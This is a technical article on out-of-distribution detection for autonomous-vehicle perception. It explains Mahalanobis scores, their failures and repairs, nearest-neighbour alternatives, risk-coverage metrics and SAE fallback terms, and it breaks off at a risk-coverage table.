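# Out-of-distribution detection for perception in autonomous vehicles: Mahalanobis scores, ensembles and the cost in coverage

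## Unfamiliar inputs, operating limits and fallback: the basic terms

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising, while a machine-learning system is running, that an input is unlike the data it was trained on. Inputs that resemble the training data are called in-distribution. The task matters for automated vehicles because they find lanes, cars and pedestrians with neural networks, which learn from labelled examples, and no collection of examples covers every road. Road works, a flood or heavy snow can make a network fail, and its ordinary output may not show the failure.

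A detector gives each input an OOD score, a number that rises as the input gets less familiar. When the score exceeds a chosen threshold, the detector raises an alarm, and the vehicle can slow down, stop or call for help. A lower threshold catches more of the dangerous inputs but also rejects more good predictions. A car that often brakes for harmless things such as shadows is not much use and may be a hazard.

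### One camera frame, from lens to brakes

Yatbaz, Dianati and Woodman, in *Introspection of DNN-based Perception Functions in Automated Driving Systems*, divide an automated driving system into sensing, perception and control. A camera on the car sends raw images to the perception networks. An object detector draws boxes around things and names them, while a semantic segmentation network gives every pixel a class, such as road or car. The planner usually receives only these results, such as a car ahead and a clear lane beside it. It uses them to predict how the scene will develop and to choose a path and a speed, which low-level controllers turn into steering and braking. If the segmentation network has labelled flood water as road, the planner has no image from which to correct the mistake.

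An OOD detector runs alongside the perception network and can take its data from several stages of processing. It can use the raw image, for instance by compressing and rebuilding it with a second network and measuring how much the copy differs from the original. It can use the values inside the perception network, as the Mahalanobis method does. The Mahalanobis score is the distance of those values from a class average, scaled by the spread of the data in each direction. The detector can also use the outputs, as with a deep ensemble, in which several networks are trained separately on the same task and their disagreement serves as an uncertainty score. It can also compare sensors, for example by checking the segmented image against the points from a lidar, a laser range scanner.

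None of these positions is clearly the best. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* that a detector that reads only the raw image is easy to develop separately from the network it guards, but for the same reason may miss failures specific to that network. The inner layers carry more information, though nobody has good rules for choosing which layer to use. Ensembles need several network passes for every frame, which puts a significant load on a car's computer.

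The alarm has no effect until something downstream responds to it. In the scheme of Yatbaz and colleagues, it can trigger a manoeuvre to a safe stop or a handover to a human, depending on the level of automation. Ferreira and colleagues describe smaller responses, such as switching to a backup sensor, cleaning fog or water drops out of the image, and falling back from an uncertain choice between "car" and "truck" to the broader class "vehicle". An operator can also store the frame for later labelling and retraining, which helps the next version of the system but not the car now on the road. Ferreira and colleagues observe that most monitoring studies cover only a simple flag, not what the vehicle does next.

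### Why softmax confidence can be high on nonsense

Classification networks already output something that looks like a confidence, so a separate detector may seem unnecessary. The trouble lies in how the network computes that number. For each class $k$ it first produces a raw score $z_k$. The softmax function then turns the raw scores into positive numbers that sum to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

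Suppose a classifier with three classes, car, pedestrian and cyclist, gives an image raw scores of 9, 4 and 3. Softmax converts these to about 99% for "car". Subtracting ten from each score leaves −1, −6 and −7, but "car" still gets about 99%, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. An image that scores poorly for every class can therefore get the same confidence as a clear photograph of a car. Because the three shares must sum to one, no probability is left for "none of these".

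Raw scores can also be high on unfamiliar inputs, because training teaches the network to separate the known classes on the training images but does not directly limit the scores for images unlike any it was trained on. Ferreira and colleagues accordingly describe softmax as a normalisation technique that was never meant to yield meaningful probabilities and is often overconfident.

Softmax confidence has some value as a warning of unfamiliar inputs. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, a review by Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), reports a comparison by Averly and Chao of five scores that engineers can add to a trained network. No score was best on every dataset and model, but the plain maximum softmax value did best overall. Softmax confidence can rank many unfamiliar inputs below familiar ones even when it is a poor estimate of probability.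 Engineers still cannot read "99%" on a flooded street as a one-in-a-hundred chance of error.

### Snow on a known street, and a truck on its side

Inputs can be unfamiliar in different ways, which call for different responses. Snow changes how a familiar street looks, but the cars and kerb keep the same correct labels. This is a covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs $p(x)$ changes while $p(y|x)$, the relation between an input and its correct label, stays the same. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and used at night. They trace such shifts to faulty sensors, weather beyond what designers expected, unbalanced data collection and moving a vehicle into a new setting, as when someone imports a car designed for American roads into Britain.

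Ferreira and colleagues use "novelty" for a new kind of object or scene. Their example is a dog crossing the road in front of a network trained on Cityscapes, a collection of labelled street images with no dog class. Any label the network gives the dog's pixels will be wrong. They reserve "semantic shift" for known classes with unusual attributes or in unusual relations to their surroundings, such as an overturned truck. The network has a "truck" label, but its training images showed trucks upright. A closed motorway ramp probably belongs with the truck, since a network may recognise each cone and barrier and the system may still miss that together they mean "do not enter". Hodge and colleagues use "semantic shift" for changes in the labels themselves, including the arrival of new classes, so they would count the dog as a semantic shift.

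These cases need different remedies, which matters more than what they are called. Image cleaning or a backup sensor may compensate for fog in a frame, but neither corrects for the overturned truck's unfamiliar orientation, and the network has no correct label for the dog. A single OOD score does not distinguish these situations for the planner. This is partly why Hodge and colleagues argue for several kinds of monitoring, since a blurred road sign and an entirely new type of sign may need different handling.

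### The training data and the operational design domain

Developers also define an operational design domain, or ODD, which is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions for which they designed a driving system. Being outside the ODD is different from being outside the training data, and a diagram by Hodge and colleagues shows why.

The diagram's largest region, W, stands for everything a vehicle could meet in the world. Region C within it is the ODD. Region M is the model's approximation of the ODD, the part that its training covers. Inside M lie some holes, marked B, where the model fails because of its structure or the way engineers trained it. The review illustrates the regions with a traffic-sign detector for a car built for the European market:

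- A Chinese traffic sign lies outside C. The developers never undertook to handle it.
- A rare European sign that appears in only a few training images lies inside C but outside M. The car is where its designers intended it to be, and the network cannot reliably read the sign.
- A sign that the network failed to learn because its training settings favoured the best overall score falls into B.

If a vehicle were meant to drive anywhere, C would cover all of W, and the gap between C and M would be even larger.

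Hodge and colleagues count B as out-of-distribution (OOD) with respect to the model. If OOD instead means "unlike the training data", a sign in B can be in-distribution, because the network can get a sign wrong even when the training set has plenty of examples of it. A detector that measures distance from the training data will tend to accept such a sign. These errors are fairly common. The leading Cityscapes segmentation model that Ferreira and colleagues cite reached a mean overlap of 84.5% between predicted and true regions on test images from the same source as its training images. A network may also handle an unfamiliar input correctly. Ferreira and colleagues therefore prefer to judge detectors by whether they catch wrong predictions, and Hodge and colleagues likewise complain of papers that treat "unfamiliar" and "unsafe" as the same.

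A vehicle can also leave its ODD without encountering unfamiliar inputs. A street one block beyond its permitted area can look exactly like the streets within it, so a camera-based detector will not flag the change, but a map and a position fix will. Weather limits are harder to enforce because rain ranges from light to heavy without a natural break. The U.S. Department of Transportation lists the difficulty of defining such boundaries among the challenges of specifying an ODD.

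### A hundred frames

In a hypothetical set of 100 camera frames, 80 are familiar and 20 are unfamiliar. Engineers set the threshold so that 95% of the familiar frames (76 of 80) pass without an alarm.

| Frames | No alarm | Alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, handled correctly | 74 | 3 | 77 |
| Familiar, system fails | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Unfamiliar, handled correctly | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Unfamiliar, system fails | 2 | 10 | 12 |
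| All | 81 | 19 | 100 |

A false alarm is an alarm on an input that the system would have handled correctly. Five of the eight false alarms fall on frames that really were unfamiliar, so the detector classified those frames correctly but the vehicle still lost a good prediction each time. A missed alarm occurs when the detector raises no alarm on an input that makes the system fail. There are four missed alarms, two of them on familiar frames.

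Coverage is the share of pixels, objects or frames on which the system accepts its own prediction, here 81%. Risk is the error rate among the accepted predictions, here 4 out of 81, or about 5%. It would be 15% if the system accepted everything. The two should be reported together, because a detector can nearly always lower its risk by accepting fewer predictions. This measure of risk counts all errors equally, although some matter more than others in driving. Ferreira and colleagues contrast missing a pedestrian with labelling a tree as a street lamp, which might not change the car's behaviour at all.

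FPR95, short for "false positive rate at 95%", is the share of OOD inputs accepted when the threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar inputs. In the example it is 5 out of 20, or 25%. Here "positive" means familiar, so a false positive is an OOD input accepted as familiar. Ferreira and colleagues use the opposite convention, in which a false positive is a valid input that the monitor rejects. A "false positive rate of 25%" may therefore mean that the monitor accepts a quarter of OOD inputs or that it rejects a quarter of valid ones. "Missed alarm" and "false alarm" are safer terms, as long as readers remember that they refer to failures of the system and not to familiarity.

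AUC is the area under the ROC curve, which plots the detector's hit rate against its false-alarm rate as the threshold moves, so it doesn't require choosing a threshold. It is the chance that the detector scores a randomly chosen bad input higher than a randomly chosen good one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The 20 unfamiliar and 80 familiar frames in the table form 1,600 pairs, of which the table shows 1,140 in the right order and 20 in the wrong order. The order of the rest depends on the individual scores, which the table doesn't give, so the AUC could lie anywhere from 0.71 to 0.99. The AUC also depends on whether "bad" means unfamiliar or wrongly handled, and published figures differ on this.

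Operational coverage is the share of driving time, roads or conditions in which the vehicle keeps working without a fallback. It cannot be calculated from a table of frames. At ten frames a second, a detector that passes 95% of familiar inputs raises an alarm every two seconds on average, even on ordinary roads. In practice, neighbouring frames look alike, so alarms would come in bursts, and a designer would probably require several in a row before the car reacted. Depending on such choices, the same 19 alarms could mean 19 interventions, one long stop, or only a log entry.

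### Fallback and the minimal risk condition

SAE International's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (J3016, last revised in April 2021) provides the usual vocabulary for what happens after the alarm. It grades automation from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 3, the system does all the driving within its operational design domain (ODD), but a person must be ready to take over. At Level 4, the system must be able to bring the vehicle to safety by itself. Level 5 removes the limits of the ODD.

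In J3016, fallback is the response to a system failure that affects driving or to an exit from the ODD. A human user performs it by taking over the driving or by bringing the vehicle to a minimal risk condition, and an automated system performs it by reaching that condition. The minimal risk condition is "a stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. An OOD alarm does not clearly match either event. The rare sign inside the ODD is not an exit, and it is a system failure only in a loose sense. However, SAE International gives the example of a Level 3 traffic-jam feature that reaches a crash scene it cannot handle and prompts the user to take over, which is close to what a designer would want from an alarm.

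Engineers often use "fallback" more broadly to mean whatever the system does when it can no longer drive normally: hand over, request remote help, switch to another controller, slow down or stop. The broad sense suits a discussion of alarms, but it conflicts with some official usage. BSI (2023), Britain's national standards body, expressly excludes fallback from remote assistance. In guidance by the industry consortium AVSC (2023), a remote human offers suggestions to a vehicle that has met conditions it was not designed for, but does not control it directly.

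The term "minimal risk" does not specify where the vehicle stops. In BSI's *Minimal risk condition*, a motorway vehicle with a minor sensor fault might pull onto the hard shoulder and switch on its hazard lights, while a slow urban shuttle with a damaged forward lidar might stop immediately. The movement that leads to the stop is called the minimal risk manoeuvre. The two simplest types in ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2024) are a straight stop and a stop within the lane.

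Falling back safely is harder when perception has failed. To pull over, the car must detect whether the shoulder is free, and Ferreira and colleagues note that it is difficult to build a simple backup controller that interprets the scene without machine learning. The common alternatives are handing control to a human, who may not react fast enough, and emergency braking, which can cause a collision on a motorway.

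The weak point in the definition is whether a stop in a live traffic lane should count. A post from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) distinguishes the *attainable* condition, the best this automated system can manage, from the *expected* condition, the best a working system could manage with the same vehicle on the same road. If a driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, or a blizzard blocks the road, stopping in the lane may be both the attainable and the expected condition. If a collision with a deer destroys critical sensors, the car could still physically reach the shoulder, and the system stops in the lane only because it cannot tell whether the way is clear. Under the Stanford proposal, that stop is a failure of the automated system, even if an excusable one.

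An OOD alarm resembles the deer strike. The wheels and brakes work and the shoulder may well be empty, but the car has no reliable reading of the space in between. A Level 4 car that responds by stopping where it is has arguably met J3016's definition of a minimal risk condition, which allows a stop in the current travel path, but it is then stationary in traffic.

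## The Mahalanobis score: how it is computed, where it fails and how it was repaired

The Mahalanobis score is a long-established OOD score that a detector computes from the activations inside the perception network. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018) applied it to ordinary trained image classifiers in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*. The method doesn't change the classifier, so a developer can add it without retraining.

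### From an image to a distance

A classifier processes an image in layers, and each layer outputs a list of numbers. The final step computes the raw class scores from the feature vector $f(x)$, the list output by the layer before it, which often has one or two thousand entries in large networks. Images of one class tend to have similar feature vectors, because the final step can separate the classes only by weighted sums of these entries.

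Engineers prepare the detector once, after training. They pass all $N$ training images through the network and average the feature vectors of the $N_c$ images in each class $c$:

$$\hat\mu_c = \frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c} f(x_i)$$

Next they measure how the vectors scatter around these averages:

$$\hat\Sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_c\sum_{i:\,y_i=c}\bigl(f(x_i)-\hat\mu_c\bigr)\bigl(f(x_i)-\hat\mu_c\bigr)^\top$$

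This is the covariance matrix, whose diagonal holds the variance of each feature and whose other entries show how pairs of features vary together. The formula compares each image with the mean of its own class but pools the results from all classes into one matrix. A separate matrix for each class would have to be estimated from far fewer images.

When a new image $x$ arrives, the detector computes its squared distance to every class mean and keeps the smallest:

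$$s(x) = \min_c\,\bigl(f(x)-\hat\mu_c\bigr)^\top \hat\Sigma^{-1}\bigl(f(x)-\hat\mu_c\bigr)$$

The inverse matrix gives deviations little weight in directions where the training data vary a lot, and a lot of weight where they hardly vary. If $s(x)$ exceeds the threshold, the detector raises an alarm. Lee and colleagues negate $s(x)$, which turns the OOD score into a confidence score. Researchers usually set the threshold so that 95% of familiar test images pass, and report FPR95.

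### A worked example in two dimensions

Suppose a network had only two features and one class, with mean (0, 0), variances of 4 and 1, and no correlation between the features. The squared distance of a point $(a, b)$ is then

$$\frac{a^2}{4} + \frac{b^2}{1}$$

The points (4, 0) and (0, 4) are both 4 units from the mean in ordinary distance. Their squared Mahalanobis distances are 4 and 16, because a deviation of 4 is two standard deviations along the first feature and four along the second.

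If the features follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, their squared distances follow a chi-square distribution with two degrees of freedom, and 95% of them fall below 5.99. A detector with that cut-off accepts (4, 0) and rejects (0, 4). The boundary is an ellipse that reaches about 4.9 units along the first axis and 2.4 along the second.

Adding a second class with mean (0, 6) and the same spread changes the result. The point (0, 4) is then 2 units from the new mean, a squared distance of 4, so the detector accepts it as a member of the second class.

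Real feature vectors give much larger squared distances. Because of how $\hat\Sigma$ is defined, the squared distances of the training images from their own class means average exactly the number of features. With 1,024 features, the average is 1,024 and the chi-square cut-off would be about 1,100. That cut-off is valid only if the features are Gaussian, so in practice engineers set the threshold using the distances of a set of familiar images instead.

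### What the softmax layer discards

The Mahalanobis score keeps a quantity that cancels out of the softmax calculation, where only the differences between class scores matter. Suppose the features of every class are Gaussian, with a mean $\mu_c$ for each class and one covariance $\Sigma$ for all. The log of the probability density of a feature vector $f$ under class $c$ is, up to a constant,

$$-\tfrac12 f^\top\Sigma^{-1}f \;+\; \mu_c^\top\Sigma^{-1}f \;-\; \tfrac12\,\mu_c^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c$$

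The first term is the same for every class, so it cancels out of the class probabilities. The rest is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, which is the form of a softmax layer. Only the cancelled term grows with the square of $f$, and without it one cannot tell from the probabilities that a vector lies far from all the data.

Lee and colleagues used this equivalence to argue that the features of a softmax classifier "might also follow" Gaussian distributions with a shared covariance. Gaussian classes with a shared covariance lead to softmax probabilities, but other distributions can too, so the converse does not hold. As a check, they classified images by their nearest class mean in Mahalanobis distance and got about the same accuracy as the softmax layer on three datasets. This is good evidence that the class means are well placed, but weaker evidence about the outer edges of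 each class, where the detector's threshold lies.

### Added noise, several layers and the tuning problem

One of the main tests used a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as cat, ship and truck. The unfamiliar images came from SVHN, a collection of house numbers from Google Street View. With the threshold set to accept 95% of the CIFAR-10 images, the plain Mahalanobis score detected 54.5% of the house numbers, compared with 32.5% for maximum softmax confidence.

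Two additions together raised the figure to 96.4%. First, the detector changes every pixel slightly to bring the image closer to its nearest class, then scores the altered image. Lee and colleagues found that this moves familiar and unfamiliar images further apart. Second, the detector takes a weighted sum of scores from several layers of the network. With either addition alone, it caught more than 91%.

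The pixel change requires an extra backward pass through the network for every frame. A more serious problem is that someone has to choose the size of the change and the layer weights. For the 96.4% result, Lee and colleagues tuned both settings using 1,000 familiar images and 1,000 images from the same unfamiliar source that they used for the test. A car's designer can't tune them this way, because there are no sample images of the next hazard the car will meet.

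They knew this and repeated the experiments, tuning on adversarial images instead of unfamiliar ones. Adversarial images are familiar images that an algorithm has altered to fool the classifier. The share of house numbers caught fell from 96.4% to 75.8%. For a network trained on CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes, it fell from 91.9% to 41.9%, which was still above the 20.3% caught using maximum softmax confidence. The drop was negligible on some pairs of datasets, but the 96.4% is still a poor guide to how well the method would detect a hazard that nobody anticipated.

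Later researchers mostly dropped the additions and computed the score only from the features just before the class scores, which leaves only the threshold to tune.

### Two strong networks with very different results

*Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) examined this simpler version on classifiers for ImageNet, a collection of more than a million training photographs in 1,000 classes. Many of the tests used NINCO, a set of unfamiliar images introduced in *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023). The usual test sets contained familiar objects mislabelled as unfamiliar, in some cases in more than half of the images, and these sets count it as an error when a detector correctly accepts such an object. To avoid this problem, Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein checked every NINCO image individually.

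On NINCO, the Mahalanobis score had an FPR95 of 58.2% with SwinV2-B and 31.3% with ViT-B16. Both networks are vision transformers, which process an image as a grid of patches. SwinV2-B is more accurate on ImageNet (87.1% against 84.5%), but the score accepted nearly twice as many unfamiliar images when it used SwinV2-B's features.

The score relies on the assumptions that the features of each class follow a Gaussian distribution and that one covariance matrix fits all classes. Müller and Hein tested both.

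Müller and Hein first examined the lengths, or norms, of the feature vectors. The squared length of a vector is a sum over all its features, and with about a thousand features the random variations largely cancel, so the vectors of a Gaussian class should have nearly equal lengths. Vectors sampled from the Gaussians they had fitted to SwinV2-B did, but the real vectors varied far more in length, both within and between classes. Quantile plots, which compare a set of values with those of a bell curve, also showed too many extreme values. ViT-B16, which was trained with a carefully tuned recipe called augreg, came close to the Gaussian pattern on both tests.

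They measured how much the variance of each class differs from the variance given by the shared covariance, averaged over all directions. The mean squared relative difference was 0.26 for SwinV2-B and 0.05 for the augreg network. Taking square roots gives a typical difference of about half the shared variance for SwinV2-B and a little over a fifth for the augreg network.

Such a mismatch causes missed alarms for classes with low variance and false alarms for classes with high variance. Suppose that, along one feature, class A has a variance of 0.5 and class B a variance of 1.5. With equally many images of each, the shared variance is 1. An input 2 units from the mean of A then gets a squared distance of 4, which falls below the cut-off of 5.99, although A's own variance would give 8. An input 2.5 units from the mean of B gets 6.25 and triggers an alarm, although B's own variance would give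 only about 4.2.

The shared matrix is also an average of the class covariances, weighted by the number of images in each class. In a road dataset with thousands of cars and few horse riders, the cars would largely determine the spread that the detector uses for riders. This is an inference from the formula, because ImageNet's classes are too similar in size to show the effect.

### Scaling every feature vector to length one

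In SwinV2-B, the OOD score rose strongly with the length of the feature vector, whether or not the image was familiar. Müller and Hein confirmed this by multiplying the vectors of the unfamiliar images by a constant and leaving those of the familiar images alone. The detector caught every unfamiliar image when the vectors were doubled in length, but accepted all of them when the vectors were halved or shrunk further, even to zero.

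The Mahalanobis formula can count a vector of zeros as familiar. A typical familiar image in SwinV2-B has a squared distance of around 1,024, because its features scatter in 1,024 directions. A vector of zeros has no such scatter, so its distance depends only on how far the nearest class mean lies from zero. Here that distance was evidently below the threshold.

The repair is to divide every feature vector by its length before doing anything else:

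$$\hat f(x) = \frac{f(x)}{\lVert f(x)\rVert_2}$$

Engineers compute the class means and the covariance matrix from these scaled vectors and scale each new vector in the same way, so only a vector's direction affects the score. Müller and Hein call this method Mahalanobis++. It needs no retraining, unfamiliar images or extra settings.

The repair lowered SwinV2-B's FPR95 on NINCO from 58.2% to 31.3%, which happens to be the figure the augreg network had reached without it. It also reduced the mismatch between class variances from 0.26 to 0.12 and spread the false alarms more evenly across classes. With the threshold set to reject 5% of familiar images, the rejected images came from 634 of the 1,000 classes before the repair and 728 after it. This spread matters because, if false alarms cluster in a few classes, a vehicle would keep losing its predictions for the same kinds of object.

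Müller and Hein repeated the comparison on 44 networks and five sets of unfamiliar images. The repair helped 41 of the networks and lowered the average FPR95 from 42.5% to 34.9%. On NINCO alone, the average fell from 53.8% to 42.9%, and the best network reached 18.4%. Two of the three exceptions were augreg networks, whose vectors already had similar lengths. For the augreg ViT-B16, scaling raised FPR95 on NINCO from 31.3% to 35.7%, so developers still have to test the repair on their own network.

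### Black and single-colour images

Bitterwolf and colleagues had also made synthetic image sets as "unit tests", including plain black and single-colour images. The Mahalanobis score often classified these as familiar, even though they look nothing like photographs and should be the easiest unfamiliar inputs to catch. Müller and Hein's explanation is that an image with little variation barely activates the network, so its feature vector is short and its score is low.

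Müller and Hein counted a test as failed if the detector accepted at least 10% of its images as familiar. Of 17 tests, SwinV2-B failed ten and a network built on the image-and-text model CLIP failed 14. With scaled vectors, both passed all 17. But 20 of the 39 networks they list still failed at least one test after scaling. Sixteen of those 20 had trained only on the standard ImageNet images. One of them, a ConvNeXt network, failed 16 tests before the repair and 15 after it.

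None of these tests involved a vehicle, but a fairly direct inference is that an unrepaired detector could score black frames, or images from a camera covered with mud, as normal. A simple check of brightness and contrast in the raw image would catch a completely dark frame, but a partly covered lens would be harder to recognise.

### Small differences in a large number of dimensions

The Mahalanobis score adds up deviations in every direction, so a large deviation in one direction can be hidden when there are many features, even if they are perfectly Gaussian. In the example with two features, an input 8 standard deviations from the mean has a squared distance of 64, far beyond the cut-off. With 2,000 features, familiar inputs have squared distances of about 2,000 on average, with a standard deviation of about 63. A shift of 8 standard deviations in one direction adds only 64, so many shifted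 inputs score lower than many familiar ones.

In *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021) found this pattern in a real network. They distinguish "far" unfamiliar inputs, such as house numbers shown to a classifier of animals and vehicles, from "near" ones that resemble the familiar classes. An overturned truck is probably closer to the near kind. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar set and CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar one, they split the score into the contribution from each direction. The 120 directions with the largest variance separated the two sets well. In all the others, familiar and unfamiliar images had similar distances, but those directions made up a large part of the sum, and the AUC was only 0.75.

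Their remedy, relative Mahalanobis distance, subtracts a second distance. They fit one more Gaussian to the whole training set without regard to class, with mean $\mu_0$ and covariance $\Sigma_0$, and compute

$$s_{\mathrm{rel}}(x) = \min_c D_c(x) - D_0(x)$$

where $D_c$ is the squared distance to class $c$ and $D_0$ the squared distance to the overall mean. A deviation that is unrelated to the classes enters both terms and roughly cancels. The relative score raised the AUC from 0.75 to 0.81.

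For example, if two classes of equal size have means (−3, 0) and (3, 0) and a variance of 1 along each axis, the whole dataset has mean (0, 0) and variances of 10 along the first axis and 1 along the second.

| Input | Distance to nearest class | Distance to whole dataset | Relative distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0), a class mean | 0 | 0.9 | −0.9 |
| (0, 0), between the classes | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| (3, 3), unusual in the second feature | 9 | 9.9 | −0.9 |
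| (3, 30), extremely unusual in the second feature | 900 | 900.9 | −0.9 |

All distances in the table are squared. By the plain score, (0, 0) and (3, 3) are equally abnormal. The relative score flags (0, 0), which belongs to neither class, and ignores the second feature because it does not help tell the classes apart. The last row shows the drawback of ignoring that feature, since an input that is extremely abnormal in it gets the same relative score as a perfect member of the class.

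Müller and Hein's results for an older network, ResNet-101, are consistent with this. Relative distance lowered FPR95 from 73.1% to 62.8% on two near test sets but raised it from 27.7% to 50.8% on three far sets. A vehicle may meet both kinds of input, and a detector tuned for a slightly unusual truck could do worse on a badly corrupted image.

The gain also depends on training. Ren and colleagues found large improvements on networks that had been pretrained on large datasets but not yet fine-tuned for the task, including a rise in AUC from 0.75 to 0.92 on a set of written requests. After they fine-tuned a vision transformer on the familiar classes, the plain score did slightly better than the relative one on the same CIFAR pair (0.94 against 0.93). They suspect that fine-tuning removes many of the features that do not distinguish the classes.

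However, more training can worsen the plain score. In an experiment with DNA sequences, its AUC fell from 0.66 to 0.53 while the classifier's test accuracy rose from 82% to 86%. The relative score improved along with the accuracy. A team that updates a network because the new version classifies better could therefore get a worse detector, and would not find out from the accuracy figures.

*Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) keeps the Mahalanobis distance but adjusts its covariance matrix. On a set of near-OOD tests with a small network, the adjustment raised the average AUC from 0.69 to 0.80. It also improved the relative Mahalanobis score.

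### More features than images

Another objection is that the training set may be too small for the number of features. Szyc, Walkowiak and Maciejewski (2021), in *Why Out-of-distribution Detection in CNNs Does Not Like Mahalanobis*, point out that ResNet-101 has 2,048 features in its last layer, while a training set may have only about 1,000 images per class. In their simulation using Gaussian data with 1,000 dimensions and 1,000 training points per class, the Mahalanobis score did no better than guessing.

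The same group looked more closely at the cause in *Out-of-distribution Detection in High-dimensional Data Using Mahalanobis Distance* (Maciejewski, Walkowiak and Szyc, 2022). A covariance matrix estimated from too few points fits those particular points too well. New points from the same distribution then appear to lie further out than the training points did. For Gaussian data, a standard result says that their average squared distance is larger by a factor of roughly

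$$\frac{n}{n-d}$$

where $n$ is the number of training points and $d$ the number of dimensions. With 5,000 points in 2,000 dimensions the factor is about 1.7, and with 20,000 points it is 1.1. In the simulations of Maciejewski and colleagues, unfamiliar points had to lie more than 62 units from the mean to stand out in the smaller sample, and more than 50 in the larger one.

If engineers set the threshold on the training images, new familiar images will exceed it too often. The vehicle will then slow down or stop for ordinary scenes, which reduces coverage. Engineers need to set the threshold on familiar images that were not used to fit the means and the matrix.

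The objection is weaker against the method of Lee and colleagues than its proponents suggest, because that method pools all classes into one matrix. For ImageNet, $n$ is more than a million, and with 1,024 features the factor is about 1.001. A shortage of images therefore cannot explain SwinV2-B's very poor results on NINCO, but the uneven vector lengths can. The objection applies fully to methods that use a separate matrix for each class, and to small or specialised datasets. In simulations with a shared matrix, two classes and 2,000 dimensions, Maciejewski and colleagues again found that results were close to chance with 1,000 points per class, but much better with 10,000.

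Simpler versions of the score, including one that ignores correlations between features and one that uses Euclidean distance, beat the full Mahalanobis distance on some datasets, but no version was best on all of them.

### Distance to the nearest training images

Comparing a new image directly with individual training images avoids both the Gaussian assumption and the covariance matrix. Szyc and colleagues replaced the Mahalanobis distance with the local outlier factor, which compares how densely training points surround the new point with how densely they surround its neighbours. A value near 1 is normal, and a higher value means the new point lies in a sparser area than its neighbours. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar set and CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar one, the local outlier factor caught 63.9% of unfamiliar images, against 53.8% for the full method of Lee and colleagues. With ImageNet as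 the familiar set, the two methods were within about three percentage points on every test. Most of those ImageNet experiments treated only 50 of the 1,000 classes as known, so they are weak evidence of how the methods compare on all 1,000.

Sun, Ming and colleagues proposed a simpler measure in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022). They scale all feature vectors to length one, compute the ordinary distance from the new vector to every training vector, and use the distance to the $k$-th nearest as the OOD score. The method makes no assumption about the shape of a class.

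*Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) describes how to set the threshold for this score. One chooses an acceptable false alarm rate, scores each image in a familiar reference set, and sets the threshold so that only that share of the scores exceeds it. For a rate of 5% and 10,000 reference images, the threshold is the 9,500th score, counting from the lowest. The false alarm rate will hold on the road only as long as familiar scenes there resemble the reference set.

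Müller and Hein tested these scores side by side on their 44 ImageNet networks. The figures are average FPR95, so lower is better.

| OOD score | Five test sets | NINCO alone |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax confidence | 52.7% | 58.9% |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 48.9% | 61.5% |
| Mahalanobis | 42.5% | 53.8% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 41.8% | 49.2% |
| Relative Mahalanobis, vectors scaled | 38.9% | 43.2% |
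| Mahalanobis, vectors scaled | 34.9% | 42.9% |

Nearest-neighbour distance did worse than the plain Mahalanobis score here, even though it avoids the assumptions that Müller and Hein had shown to be false. One likely reason is that it treats every direction alike, whereas even an imperfect covariance matrix records which directions normally vary. On smaller networks trained on CIFAR-100, nearest-neighbour distance did slightly better than the plain score, but the scaled Mahalanobis score again beat both.

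Even in the best row, the scaled score let through on average about 43% of the NINCO images at a threshold that rejected 5% of the familiar ones. The test images are also whole photographs with one label each, while a driving network has to judge many objects in every frame.

Memory also matters in a car's computer. With 1,000 classes and 1,024 features, the Mahalanobis score requires storing the class means and one matrix, about two million numbers in all. Nearest-neighbour distance requires storing the feature vectors of the training images, more than a billion numbers for ImageNet unless engineers keep only a sample. *Far Away in the Deep Space* (2022) applies the nearest-neighbour idea to segmentation networks, which produce a grid of feature vectors for each image, and compares these vectors with a stored library.

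## Rejecting uncertain pixels: segmentation networks trained on Cityscapes and tested elsewhere

A segmentation network makes about two million predictions for one Cityscapes image, one per pixel, and a detector can accept or reject each separately. Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance on Autonomous Driving Datasets*, gave every pixel a Mahalanobis score and discarded the labels of pixels that scored too high. They tested three networks, trained on city streets in and around Germany, on images from other cities, cameras and countries. They measured how many pixels they had to reject to bring each network's errors below a fixed limit.

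### Selective prediction and the risk-coverage curve

A model that may decline to answer is a selective classifier. The idea goes back at least to Chow's work on character recognition in 1957, and El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, set out the definitions that later researchers use. A classifier $f$ labels an input $x$, and a selection function $g$ equals 1 if the system accepts the label and 0 if it rejects it. Coverage $\phi$ and risk $R$ are then

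$$\phi = E[g(x)], \qquad R = \frac{E[\ell(f(x),y)\,g(x)]}{\phi}$$

where $y$ is the correct label and $\ell$ is the loss, in the simplest case 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. Plotting risk against coverage for every possible threshold gives the risk-coverage curve.

Suppose a detector ranks ten predictions from most to least familiar, and the sixth, ninth and tenth are wrong.

| Accepted | Coverage | Errors accepted | Risk |
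|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 100% | 3 | 30% |
| First eight | 80% | 1 | 12.5% |
| First six | 60% | 1 | 16.7% |
| First five | 50% | 0 | 0% |

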